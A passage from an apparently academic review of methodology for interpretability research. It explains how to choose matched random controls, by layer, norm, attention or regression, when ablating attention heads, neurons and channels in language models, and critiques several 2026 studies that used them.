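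In Huang's experiment, the five chosen heads accounted for about half of the net effect of all 144 heads (calculated from Huang's averages). Neurons' effects can be even more unequal. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true and set individual neurons to the activation they had on the opposite statement. One neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two in each of the other models, accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of each model's ability to tell true from false on this measure. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons, so if we drew 1,000 random sets of five, the chance that at least one set contained the important neuron would be about 1%.

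A random control therefore behaves differently for neurons and heads. Random neurons usually have almost no effect on a given task, so a candidate can beat them with a small effect. The effect of random heads depends more on which ones are drawn. A random set of five heads from GPT-2 small includes at least one of Huang's five heads 16% of the time, and a random set of 20 does 53% of the time. In Kendiukhov's study, ablating 20 random heads significantly lowered the score, but ablating 50 did not. That would be strange if heads had roughly equal effects, but it makes sense if the result depends on whether the draw includes a few influential heads.

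The share of components with little effect also varies by task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to each head in four Llama 3 models. They trained the gates so that the model would predict the right answers, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. A head counts as helpful if its gate stays open under both pressures, and as irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure. About 63% of heads were irrelevant for syntax questions and 65% for commonsense questions, but 39% for mathematics. A randomly drawn head is therefore more likely to be irrelevant to syntax than to mathematics, which makes it a weaker control for claims about syntax.

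### Directions and anisotropy

Directions differ mainly because activations are anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more along some directions than others. In a 1,000-dimensional space where ten directions share 90% of the variance equally, each of the ten has 9% of the variance, while a random direction has 0.1% on average, which is 90 times less. Replacing the projection onto a random direction with its average therefore removes very little of the variance.

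Patrawala and colleagues show that how unusual a negative cosine between two layers' outputs looks depends heavily on the null model. If two vectors in 4,096 dimensions have independent, normally distributed entries, a cosine below −0.1 is about a six-standard-deviation event. When they instead drew vectors independently from the two layers' real outputs, a typical case of one layer opposing the next was only about three standard deviations from the null model's prediction. Real outputs share preferred directions, so even unrelated ones can have sizeable cosines. A later section covers how to draw random directions that respect this structure.

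### Redundancy

The attributes so far belong to one component at a time. Redundancy does not. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, and compare them with two heads that are both needed:

| Heads removed | Performance lost if either head suffices | Performance lost if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| the first | 0 | 1 |
| the second | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The model depends equally on each pair, since ablating both heads in either pair removes the behaviour. But an experiment that ablates heads singly and averages the effects, as Huang's did, gives the first pair a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, so the first pair would look no better than random heads. The gradient would not reveal the first pair's importance either, because a small change to one head makes no difference while the other is intact.

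Wang and colleagues (2023) documented heads compensating for the removal of others in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying the recipient in a sentence. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

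*The Hydra Effect* (2023) used a toy model to distinguish two ways in which removing a component can leave the output unchanged. In erasure, a later component always cancels the first one's contribution, so it never reaches the output. In self-repair, the later component adds nothing while the first one works, but supplies the missing value when the first is removed. Ablating the first component has no effect in either case, even though it contributes to the output in self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) concluded, according to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

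Recent measurements show how much self-repair varies. When heads are removed, their direct contribution to the output is lost. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides this loss into the harm that reaches the output and three kinds of compensation. First, suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the word about to be predicted, lower it less. Second, all other heads and MLPs change what they contribute. Third, the final normalisation changes. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important name-copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair (logits are the model's raw scores for words). Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51.

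Gupta and colleagues then compared how six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, recovered from an equal loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored all of it and overshot slightly, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 logits of the loss remained. The small model normally suppresses the right answer by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model has much less suppression to release. Two heads that write equally useful vectors can therefore have very different ablation effects in different models. Further training can also change repair within a single model. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of one of GPT-2's name movers grew as the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same task.

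Ahmad and colleagues propose that compensating components counteract a signal all the time, rather than switching on when another component fails. Removing the signal then also removes their opposition to it. A later component's contribution changed roughly linearly as they weakened the signal. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed it. They chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. If compensation usually works this way, researchers could detect much of it in the undamaged model. Across the four models, the alignment between the two components' weights predicted how strongly they were coupled (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

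Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head that does nothing until it is needed can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a truly irrelevant head. Only removing the heads that it backs up tells the two apart. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

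The same study shows that redundancy holds between particular components, since the eight backup heads compensate for the name movers and not for just any heads whose loss does similar damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those closest to the name movers in depth, in damage to task performance and in overall change to the output. Removing the 16 best-matched sets did not reveal the backups, which then outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly less than chance. Nam and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they fitted their gates ten times to the same model, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one fit, but in most models fewer than 5% helped with syntax or commonsense in all ten. Some of this variation may be noise in the fitting, but it is what we would expect if several sets of heads can each do the task.

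Redundancy can break exchangeability even when the individual components are all alike. Suppose a model has 144 heads that don't differ in layer, norm or single-ablation effect. They form 72 pairs, either head of a pair is enough for some function, and all functions matter equally. If the candidate is one of these pairs, ablating it destroys a function. Ablating two random heads does so only if they are partners, which has a probability of 1 in 143. The candidate therefore gets a p-value of about 0.007 just because its heads are partners. A fair control would be another redundant pair, but finding one in a model the size of GPT-2 small might require ablating all 10,296 possible combinations of two heads.

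## How is a matched control drawn, and what if no match exists?

Redundancy is hard to match because measuring it requires joint ablations. Layer, contribution norm and activation scale are easier to match because researchers can record them for every component before ablating anything. They can then choose decoys that closely match the candidate on these attributes and rely on conditional exchangeability. Matching methods differ in how closely the decoys match the candidate and in what else they assume.

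### Matching heads by layer

To match a set of heads by layer, a researcher counts how many heads the candidate set has in each layer, draws the same number at random from each of those layers, and ablates the random set in the same way. Repeating the draw gives the reference distribution. Each random set has the same depth profile as the candidate set, so the same number of later blocks can amplify or repair the damage. The method assumes that heads in the same layer do not differ in any other way that affects both their selection and their effect. In the invented model with 144 heads, a candidate set with three early and two late heads would be compared with random sets of the same make-up, which average 0.064, instead of sets drawn uniformly from all heads, which average 0.025.

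Matching only the number of components can produce a badly misleading control. As a control for removing chosen layers, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials. One trial removed the first layer and gave a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) of 204,370. The other four trials kept that layer and averaged about 350. The mean over all five is about 41,000, almost entirely because one trial removed the first layer.

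A looser form of layer matching fixes only the range of layers, not the count in each layer. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how audio language models track speakers, used both forms on the model Ultravox. The two sets matched only by range both scored higher than eight of the ten sets with exact layer counts. This is weak evidence that the two forms differ, since it would happen about 9% of the time if they were equivalent. But exact counts are no harder to draw, so there is little reason to use the looser form.

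### Adding a second attribute

Stratification extends the same idea. A researcher sorts the heads in each layer by a property such as contribution norm and divides them into, for example, five groups of equal size. Each decoy set then has the same number of heads as the candidate in every group of every layer. Kadir and Sonntag formed five such groups by attention to the image, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) divided the individual weights in each weight matrix into ten groups by absolute size.

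This matches the layer exactly but the second attribute only to within the width of a group. It works only if the remaining differences do not matter, which is doubtful at the top of a long-tailed distribution. Suppose the ten heads in a layer write vectors of length 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20. The top fifth contains only the heads of length 8 and 20, so if the candidate is the head of length 20, its control has length 8, less than half as long.

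Narrower groups would make the matches closer, but each group would contain few heads. Five groups in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers make 60 combinations for 144 heads, or 2.4 heads in each, so a candidate head has fewer than two possible replacements on average. When a group had no unused heads left, Kadir and Sonntag drew from the nearest group in the same layer. This is sensible, but each substitution makes the match less close, so readers need to know how many there were.

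Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each candidate component with the most similar non-candidate, without using groups. The researcher sets a limit, called a caliper, on how far apart the two may be. *DV-Lens* (2026) matched columns of weight matrices this way. It replaced each chosen column with one from the same matrix whose norm ranked within 5% of the original's, or with the nearest available rank if there was none. Interventions on the chosen columns succeeded 30.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for the matched ones. The gap is large, but the fallback removes the caliper where matches are scarce. Components with neighbouring ranks can also have very different norms, such as the heads of length 8 and 20 in the ten-head layer above.

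*ObserverBench* (2026) matched a control to each of eight heads. Each control came from the same layer and the same key-value group (heads that share key and value weights), and had a similar output norm and attended about as selectively. The matching had to ignore ablation effects, because controls chosen to do equal damage could never show a difference. On 256 fresh prompts, ablating the eight heads lowered the model's output margin much more than ablating their controls did.

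Pairs like these also allow a permutation test. If the two heads in each pair are interchangeable, swapping their labels in any of the eight pairs gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. The test is valid only if the matches are close. If each candidate head writes slightly longer vectors than its partner, the difference biases all eight comparisons in the same direction.

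### Matching the total instead of each member

If no single component is as large as the candidate, several smaller ones may together match its size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied sparse-autoencoder features that are active both when a model answers a question directly and when it writes out its reasoning first. For one control, they added features active only in the direct answer to a set, in random order, until the length of the set's combined vector matched the candidate's within a tolerance.

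This matches the length of the vector that the ablation removes, but not the number of features or the vector's angle to the gradient. It assumes that, if the claim were false, a few long contributions and many short ones with the same total length would do equal damage on average.

The method also needs enough features to draw from. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, an average of 13.4 features were shared between the two kinds of answer, and 4.2 were active in the direct answer alone. If all the features' vectors were at right angles to one another, those 4.2 would have to be about 1.8 times as long as the shared ones for their sum to have the same length. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the pool of possible controls contained fewer features on average than the candidate.

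For Llama on LogiQA, ablating the norm-matched features lowered the probability of the answer by 0.065, over 40% of the drop of about 0.15 from ablating the shared features, although Wang and colleagues describe the effects of their controls as close to zero. If some of the control sets were below the target length, a full match would probably narrow the gap between the two effects further.

### Adjusting by regression

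Regression uses all the components instead of picking out similar ones. The researcher fits an equation to the components outside the candidate, such as

effect = a + b₁ × contribution norm + b₂ × activation scale,

separately for each layer or with a term for the layer. The equation predicts the candidate's effect from its attributes, and the researcher compares the candidate's deviation from the prediction with the deviations of the other components. This removes the part of the gap that the attributes explain, but only if the equation has the right form. Ranking the deviations also requires them to scatter equally widely for small and large components.

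*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) used both matching and regression to examine one attention head in Gemma 4 31B. Ablating this head did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating a head matched on activation norm or one matched on activation variability, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating one matched on the norm of its output weights. Each control matched a single attribute, so none of them ruled out a combined effect of several attributes. The norm of the output weights is also a questionable attribute to match on, because its scale is arbitrary.

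The regression covered the 32 heads in the same layer and used four attributes, which explained 15% of the variance in the ablation effects. Four irrelevant attributes would explain about 13% by chance (4/31). The regression therefore gives almost no information about how much of the head's effect those attributes account for, and one layer rarely has enough heads to make such a regression much more informative.

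### Rules for the draw

Most matched designs exclude the candidate's components from the pool. If a search produced a longer list of promising components, it makes sense to exclude them all, because otherwise the controls may also have the claimed property. *Inherited Heads* usually draws from outside the top 100 heads in its search. As explained earlier, exclusion also makes the p-value inexact, especially in small strata. Among the 24 early heads of the invented model, exclusion rules out the 73% of random sets of five that contain at least one of the candidate's five heads. Researchers can report both comparisons, using draws that may include the candidate's heads for the p-value and draws that exclude them to estimate how far the candidate exceeds the rest.

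Heads within a decoy set are sampled without replacement, because the same head can't be ablated twice. Different sets may overlap, but researchers should check how many distinct sets the strata allow. If each of five candidate heads shares its stratum with just one other head, only one decoy set is possible once the candidates are excluded. Drawing 1,000 times then produces the same set 1,000 times, and if the candidate set has the larger effect, the usual formula gives p = 1/1,001. But there is only one distinct comparison, which cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

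The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 draws, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which passes the 5% threshold only if the researcher runs a single test. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets of heads. To pass a standard correction for twelve tests, the best set needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 draws. They therefore drew 250 for the two most promising sets, and both passed with a corrected p-value of 0.048. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested the neurons linked to each of 16 constructs, which takes at least 319 draws, and used 320. By the end of training, 8 of the 16 had a larger effect than every random set. Both studies drew barely more than the minimum, so a single random set with a larger effect than a candidate would have doubled the candidate's p-value and made its result non-significant.

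Drawing many sets also guards against relying on an unusual control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally reported one layer-matched random set per condition. In Pythia 1B, that set had a large effect, but eight further draws showed that the size of the effect depended mostly on the draw. In OLMo 1B, the original set was typical, and the sets' effects had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points. The paper recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect and accepts one when the effect is small. Accepting one draw is risky because effects are long-tailed, so most single draws will look harmless even if a substantial minority of sets do serious damage.

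For the same reason, standard deviations are a poor unit for measuring effects. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few random sets contained neurons that the model depends on heavily, and the spread of the random effects kept growing with more draws. The study therefore reported differences from the random mean in nats, and used ranks for the individual constructs.

Finally, a study should publish a table that compares the candidate with its decoys on each attribute. Here is an invented example for five heads in a 12-layer model:

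| Attribute | Candidate | Uniform decoys | Layer-matched | Layer- and norm-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average layer | 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| average contribution norm | 12 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| largest contribution norm | 30 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The last column looks like a fairly good match on average norm, but the bottom row shows that the candidate contains a head with twice the norm of any head in a typical decoy set. If that head causes most of the damage, the other four matches hardly matter.

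### When there is nothing to match with

Matching requires common support, meaning that possible decoys exist across the candidate's range of attribute values. *Synthesizing the Counterfactual* (2026), a study of whether palliative care affects depression in patients' spouses, explains that without common support the algorithm pairs people with others who are unlike them, because it still returns the closest match available. A strict caliper prevents such pairs but leaves some people without a match.

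Interpretability researchers often find no match, because they tend to select components for being extreme. The head sets that Kadir and Sonntag tested directed three to six times as much attention to the image as any of 1,200 layer-matched random sets. Drawing more layer-matched sets, however many, is unlikely to produce a match.

### A channel that looked special

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, show how a poorly matched control can create an apparent discovery. In every transformer examined so far, a few channels (individual coordinates of the residual stream) reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value, usually at the first token. These massive activations are linked to attention sinks, uninformative tokens that heads attend to when nothing else is relevant. McClendon and colleagues wanted to know whether training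 regulates the largest channel in particular.

The researchers trained a transformer with 51 million parameters, took a checkpoint, and either zeroed or doubled the weights in every layer that write to the largest channel. They then resumed training for 200 to 300 steps, alongside an unchanged copy that saw the same data in the same order. Training rebuilt the channel after they zeroed the weights. When they doubled the weights during the phase in which large channels were shrinking, training shrank the channel back down.

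For comparison, they did the same to a random channel whose writing weights had nearly the same norm. Despite this match, the random channel's activation was much smaller, so its weaker response doesn't establish that training regulates the largest channel specifically. Weight norm and activation can even move in opposite directions. In one run, the norm of the largest channel's weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while its activation fell.

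McClendon and colleagues therefore matched the size of the disturbance. They measured the root mean square (RMS) of all the channels at the sink token (the vector's length divided by the square root of the number of channels). In one copy of the model, they doubled the largest channel. In another, they scaled up the 16 largest channels by a common factor, chosen so that the RMS matched the first copy's to within 3%. The first change altered the vector's direction 11 times as much as the second.

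| Disturbance | Share of the excess that training removed |
|---|---|
| largest channel alone | 73% |
| 16 largest channels, same RMS | 71% |
| a small random channel | about 20% |

The largest channel looks special when compared with the small channel, but not when the control is an equally large disturbance spread over 16 channels. Training responds almost equally strongly whether the disturbance is concentrated in the largest channel or spread over the 16. This does not mean the largest channel is irrelevant, because it is one of the 16.

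Two other measurements agree. In theory, the gradient at the sink token is inversely proportional to the token's overall RMS, so their product should stay constant whichever channel the researchers ablate. The product was 0.94 without the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 without one of the other large ones. Normalisation also multiplies each channel by a learned factor. The largest channel's factor was 0.69, well below the typical 1.25 but within the range of about 0.65 to 0.84 for the eight largest channels.

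These comparisons were possible because the small model has other channels nearly as large as the largest. To check whether that holds elsewhere, McClendon and colleagues ranked the channels in the Pythia models by size and found the largest ratio between adjacent channels in the top 15. In Pythia-410m, this ratio rose from close to 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. Over most of the same run, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 0.55 to 0.99. A fully trained model of this kind has no comparable channels outside the leading few. The conclusion that the largest channel is not special therefore rests on a small, briefly trained model, and McClendon and colleagues do not extend it to fully trained ones.

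### Too few heads left in a layer

The pool can also run out because the candidate takes up most of it. *Thought Anchors* ablated the heads with the most sharply peaked attention, which it calls receiver heads, in a reasoning model with 1,920 heads. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems. Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or controls drawn at random from the same layers. With 256 heads ablated, accuracy fell to 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for controls, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. A clear difference appeared only with 512 heads ablated, when accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for controls (p = 0.02).

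The 512-head condition is also the one in which matching failed. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were now receiver heads, leaving too few others for the control. In those layers, the study used the heads with the least peaked attention, even if they were receiver heads. For example, if 24 of a layer's 40 heads are receiver heads, only 16 others remain, so 8 of the 24 control heads, or a third, must also be receiver heads.

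Overlap makes the two conditions more alike, so it probably shrank the difference between them. But the control was no longer random in those layers, so the result can't be read as a rank among random sets. The significance test compared accuracy across 32 problems, so it accounts for variation between problems but not between choices of control heads. All the evidence that receiver heads matter more than others in their layers therefore comes from a condition that removes over a quarter of the model's heads and lacks a fully random, non-overlapping control.

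### What to do without a match

When part of the candidate has no match, one option is to restrict the claim to the part that does. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compared interventions of equal norm on 112 inputs, three of which had no match within the tolerance. Its paired comparison leaves those three out, and the paper states that its count for all 112 includes them. Losing three inputs changes little, but when the unmatched cases are the largest components, they may be the ones that prompted the study.

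Researchers can avoid some of this by limiting how many components they select from each layer. *ObserverBench* took at most two heads per layer, and one version of Kadir and Sonntag's experiment took exactly three, which left enough heads for controls in every layer. However, the limit also changes which heads are in the candidate set. Blocking the best-performing set's access to the image had an effect of 0.126 when Kadir and Sonntag chose the top 100 heads overall, and 0.046 when they chose the top three from each layer, 108 in all.

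A comparison between sets, like the one with 16 channels, can work when no single component is large enough, but it also has limits. Suppose that in the fully trained Pythia-410m, the top three channels are equally large and together hold 99% of the squared length. Doubling one of them would add 99% of the original total. To add the same amount using all the remaining channels, which hold 1%, a researcher would have to make them ten times as large, far outside their normal range.

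A researcher can also extrapolate with a regression, provided they state the equation. McClendon and colleagues recommend fitting the trend only to channels well below the largest, then checking the largest channels against it. Including the channels just below the largest can pull down the upper end of the curve and make the largest channel look like an outlier. They also require at least ten channels per group because they have twice seen clear differences disappear in larger samples.

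The shape of the curve remains an assumption. Suppose the components available for the fit write vectors of length up to 5, and their effects are 0.01 times the length. A linear fit then predicts an effect of 0.5 at length 50. Adding a small quadratic term, 0.0002 times the length squared, raises the prediction by only 10% at length 5 but doubles it at length 50. Noisy measurements on small components could easily miss this term, and some curvature is to be expected when an ablation moves the residual stream a long way. *Synthesizing the Counterfactual* filled the gaps in its medical data with synthetic people from a generative model, which allowed close matches. This is also extrapolation, because the model learned from data that lacked such people.

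Sometimes no reasonable control exists. A standard transformer has one MLP block per layer, so a whole block has no layer-matched control, and nothing else in the network occupies the first layer's position. A researcher can still report how much damage ablating the component does, with a confidence interval, and where the component ranks among all the others. But the researcher can't test in that network whether ablating it does more damage than ablating a comparable component.

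## What happens to findings about attention heads when controls are matched?

Early controls for sets of heads often matched only the number of components removed. In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared published circuits with random circuits that had the same number of connections, and found that a circuit could pass this comparison while failing much stricter tests. They examined four circuits from trained transformers and two from artificial networks that a compiler had generated from a program. To pass the strict tests, a circuit had to perform as well as the whole model, contain everything the model uses for the task and have no superfluous connections. Both artificial circuits passed all three. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for identifying a recipient and for comparing years, passed none, yet removing either did significantly more harm than removing random circuits of the same size. Shi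 and colleagues could delete about a fifth of the connections in the first circuit and half of those in the second with little effect on how well each reproduced the model.

Matching on size also assumes that removing more of the network does more damage, but whether it does depends on the kind of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from slightly altered prompts, removing either of the GPT-2 small circuits did more damage than removing the whole network. This did not happen with zero ablation.

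Three studies from 2026 matched heads on layer and, in two cases, on further attributes. They show which kinds of finding tend to survive.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Of the five heads that Huang selected for continuing a repeated sequence, three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Each layer-matched set therefore contained the same number of other heads from each of these layers. The layer-matched sets had an average effect of 0.051 nats, compared with 0.412 for Huang's five heads and 0.029 for sets drawn uniformly. Nine in ten layer-matched sets had effects between 0.001 and 0.098, and none of the 1,000 reached the effect of Huang's five heads (p = 0.001).

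This p-value, like the one from the uniform draws, is weaker evidence than it looks because Huang selected the heads for their effects. The three from the first layer must be the three strongest there, and each of the other two must be the strongest in its own layer, so if the ranking is stable, hardly any layer-matched set could have a larger effect. There are only 10,164 possible layer-matched sets (84 × 11 × 11), so Huang could have checked them all instead of sampling.

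The other heads in those layers have, on average, about an eighth of the candidate's effect, so depth alone explains only a small part of that effect.

Huang removed the five heads one at a time, never together. If their effects added up, removing all five would lower the log-probability by 2.06 nats and leave the right word with about an eighth of its original probability. The true joint effect could be smaller or larger, for the candidate set and for every decoy set, because all the scores are averages of single-head effects. The result therefore leaves open whether the five heads form a circuit. Huang also used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the effect may come from activations that never occurred in training.

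Huang applied layer matching only to the effect on copying. The test of task specificity used control heads from the whole network, and the candidate did not clearly pass even this looser test (p = 0.078, then 0.274 in the larger rerun). Ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to a simple sum by 0.273 nats on average. This is two thirds of the effect on copying and about 15 times the effect of random heads on sums (calculated from Huang's averages). The heads that Huang selected in DistilGPT2 look much more specialised. Ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.586 nats for copying but only 0.094 for sums, where random heads lowered it by 0.057.

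A layer-matched test of specificity would need no new ablations, because Huang had already measured every head on both tasks. Such a test might weaken the GPT-2 small result further. Every later block can read a first-layer head's output, so the difference between a head's effects on two unrelated tasks may vary more among first-layer heads than among ordinary heads.

### Twelve sets of heads in a vision-language model

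Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by where they attend, without using their measured effects, so the selection did not guarantee that the heads would beat the controls. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text and has 1,152 heads in 36 layers. They showed the model strips of six pictures, asked about one of them and measured each head's attention to that picture. They took the 100 highest-scoring heads as a candidate set.

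Kadir and Sonntag repeated this procedure in twelve ways. They used either comic panels or photographs, and the question identified the picture by its position or by a description of its content. They recorded attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the answer. Two random halves of the same data gave nearly identical sets, with 96 to 99 heads in common. When they recorded attention from different tokens, only about half of the heads stayed in the set.

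To test whether the model needs a set of heads, Kadir and Sonntag blocked those heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. They scored each set by how much the probability of the right answer fell, minus how much it fell with an unrelated photograph, which gave the model no useful information. The two highest-scoring sets, at 0.116 and 0.126, were both selected using the attention of the question's tokens on questions that described the picture. For each of them, 250 layer-matched control sets averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the two sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above their controls.

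This distance is so large partly because blocking random sets does almost nothing. Blocking either candidate lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model usually still answered correctly. The size of an effect matters as well as its rank. In a separate test, Kadir and Sonntag hid one of four pictures from each set. Two sets selected by the last token's attention had larger effects than all 100 of their random sets, but those effects were only 0.004 and 0.001 out of a possible 0.716. The strongest set in that test had an effect of 0.381.

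Blocking attention to the image might have a larger effect on some heads simply because they attend to it more strongly. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew another 20 control sets for each candidate, matched on both layer and attention to the image. Seven of the twelve candidates had a larger effect than all 20 sets of each kind of control, so the extra matching removed none of the main effects.

The attention match was probably incomplete, however, because the candidates attended to the image so much more than other heads in their layers. Kadir and Sonntag do not report how much of that difference remained after the second matching. Better evidence comes from sets with *more* attention to the image than the strongest candidates:

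| Set of 100 heads | Average share of attention on the image | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| layer-matched random sets | about 5% | about 0 |
| the two strongest candidates | about 17% | 0.116 and 0.126 |
| selected by description and last token | about 24% | 0.002 and −0.002 |
| the 100 heads that attend most to the image | highest possible | −0.002 |

Attention to the image can't explain the candidates' effect unless that attention matters only at intermediate levels. If researchers can't find a match for an extreme candidate, they can sometimes test components that are even more extreme in the same respect.

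Matching heads on attention can also mean not matching them on layer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained a chosen set of heads to improve how a model compares images, and compared the results with those from training control heads. The controls included random heads from the same layers and heads with similar attention from any layer. In one of four comparisons, the attention-matched heads closed about 40% of the gap between the random heads and the chosen ones. In the other three, they did about as well as random heads. Because the attention-matched heads came from different layers and had more trainable parameters, the 40% cannot be attributed to attention alone.

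### What a single random set can establish

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the same twelve sets could steer the model. They arranged four photographs in a grid and forced the heads to attend either to the photograph with the right answer or to a wrong one. The score was the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two conditions, so a set that fully controlled the answer would score 1. The candidate sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual layer-matched control sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. No candidate ranked higher than third against its 20 controls (p = 0.14).

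When random sets vary this much, comparing a candidate with only one of them is unreliable. Going by the reported ranks, a candidate beat 57% of its own controls on average, so a researcher who drew one control for each of the twelve candidates would expect about seven to look better than random. The highest-ranked candidate would have looked better than random against 18 of its 20 controls.

According to Kadir and Sonntag, two published studies each used only one random set of heads as a baseline. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) forced 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one panel of a six-panel comic strip. The model's answer then described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance, while forcing random heads failed to redirect the answer. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) masked the 20 heads that attended most to the object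 named in the prompt. Across eleven models and five benchmarks, this lowered accuracy at locating the object by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect.

Relying on a single random draw is a much smaller problem for the masking result. In Kadir and Sonntag's test, the 250 random sets gave such similar results that any one of them would have led to the same conclusion about the two strongest candidates. Park and colleagues tested a different task and did not match their random heads by layer, but a gap of tens of percentage points is unlikely to come from an unlucky draw. They chose the scoring method that found the most damaging heads, which favours large effects, but the heads also mattered in models and benchmarks not used in that choice.

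For steering, Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with only one random set, which is too little to support their conclusion that the effect is specific to gaze heads. Kadir and Sonntag's results do not refute that conclusion, because their test did not reproduce the effect. They used different images, a different layout and lettered answers instead of descriptions, and under those conditions heads selected from comics with the Gaze Heads method hardly steered the model (−0.003). The missing experiment would repeat the original comic-strip test with many random sets from the same layers.

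Separate evidence suggests that gaze heads are a distinctive group. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads with its own method and task, and 23 of them are in the published top 100. It estimates that a random set of 32 would include 2.8 of the top 100, assuming draws from all 1,152 heads. The 32 heads are all in layers 19 to 34, however. If the published 100 are too, a random set from those 16 layers would include about 6 of them. The overlap of 23 is still large by comparison, but it shows only that two methods find similar heads, not that these heads steer better than others.

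A closer match can raise a candidate's rank as well as lower it. When controls were matched on attention as well as layer, four of the twelve candidates beat all 20 of their control sets at steering, although none had beaten all 20 layer-matched sets. If the candidates were no different from their controls, we would expect only about 0.6 of the twelve to do this. But the four results are not independent. Two of them use the same question and attention source, one on comics and the other on photographs, and share 91 of their 100 heads. With only 20 controls each, no candidate could pass a correction for twelve tests.

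Steering strength may matter more than either kind of matching. The intervention adds a constant to a head's attention scores for the target picture and subtracts it for the other pictures. A constant of 3 multiplies the weight of the target relative to the text by about 20. Gandikota and Bau's released code uses 10,000 by default, and Kadir and Sonntag used the same value in their main experiment. At that strength, a steered head gives practically all of its attention to the target, leaving almost none for the text. This might explain why random sets varied so widely, since cutting heads off from text can greatly lower accuracy. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked 200 random heads from attending to text, accuracy on questions the model could answer from text alone fell by 0.72.

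In a small pilot with a constant of 3, the two sets of heads that had mattered most under masking scored 0.869 and 0.789. The random sets for the first ranged from −0.279 to 0.029, and those for the second from −0.059 to 0.347. Kadir and Sonntag drew only five random sets per candidate, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/6. The pilot suggests that these heads may steer the model effectively at moderate strength, and that a control at the default strength hid the difference. Some of Kadir and Sonntag's later comparisons, across eight benchmarks and several further models, used one random draw per set, so their steering results have the same weakness as the baseline they criticise.

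### One head in Gemma 4 31B

*Borrowed Geometry*, an independent preprint by Abay Bektursun from May 2026, took a single layer of Gemma 4 31B, kept its text-trained weights fixed and trained small networks around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. Head 28 of that layer was of interest because it attends strongly to matching words in English text, and because removing it in a separate experiment had greatly reduced the model's ability to copy strings of bits.

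Ablating head 28 lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0% over 30 attempts. Ablating head 5 of the same layer lowered it to 46.7%, so head 28 did 3.2 times as much damage. But Bektursun chose head 5 for its low score on matching words, not at random, and it ranked only 23rd of the layer's 32 heads in damage. Ablating one of the 31 heads other than head 28 lowered the success rate by 25.0 points on average, so head 28 was about 2.1 times as damaging as their average.

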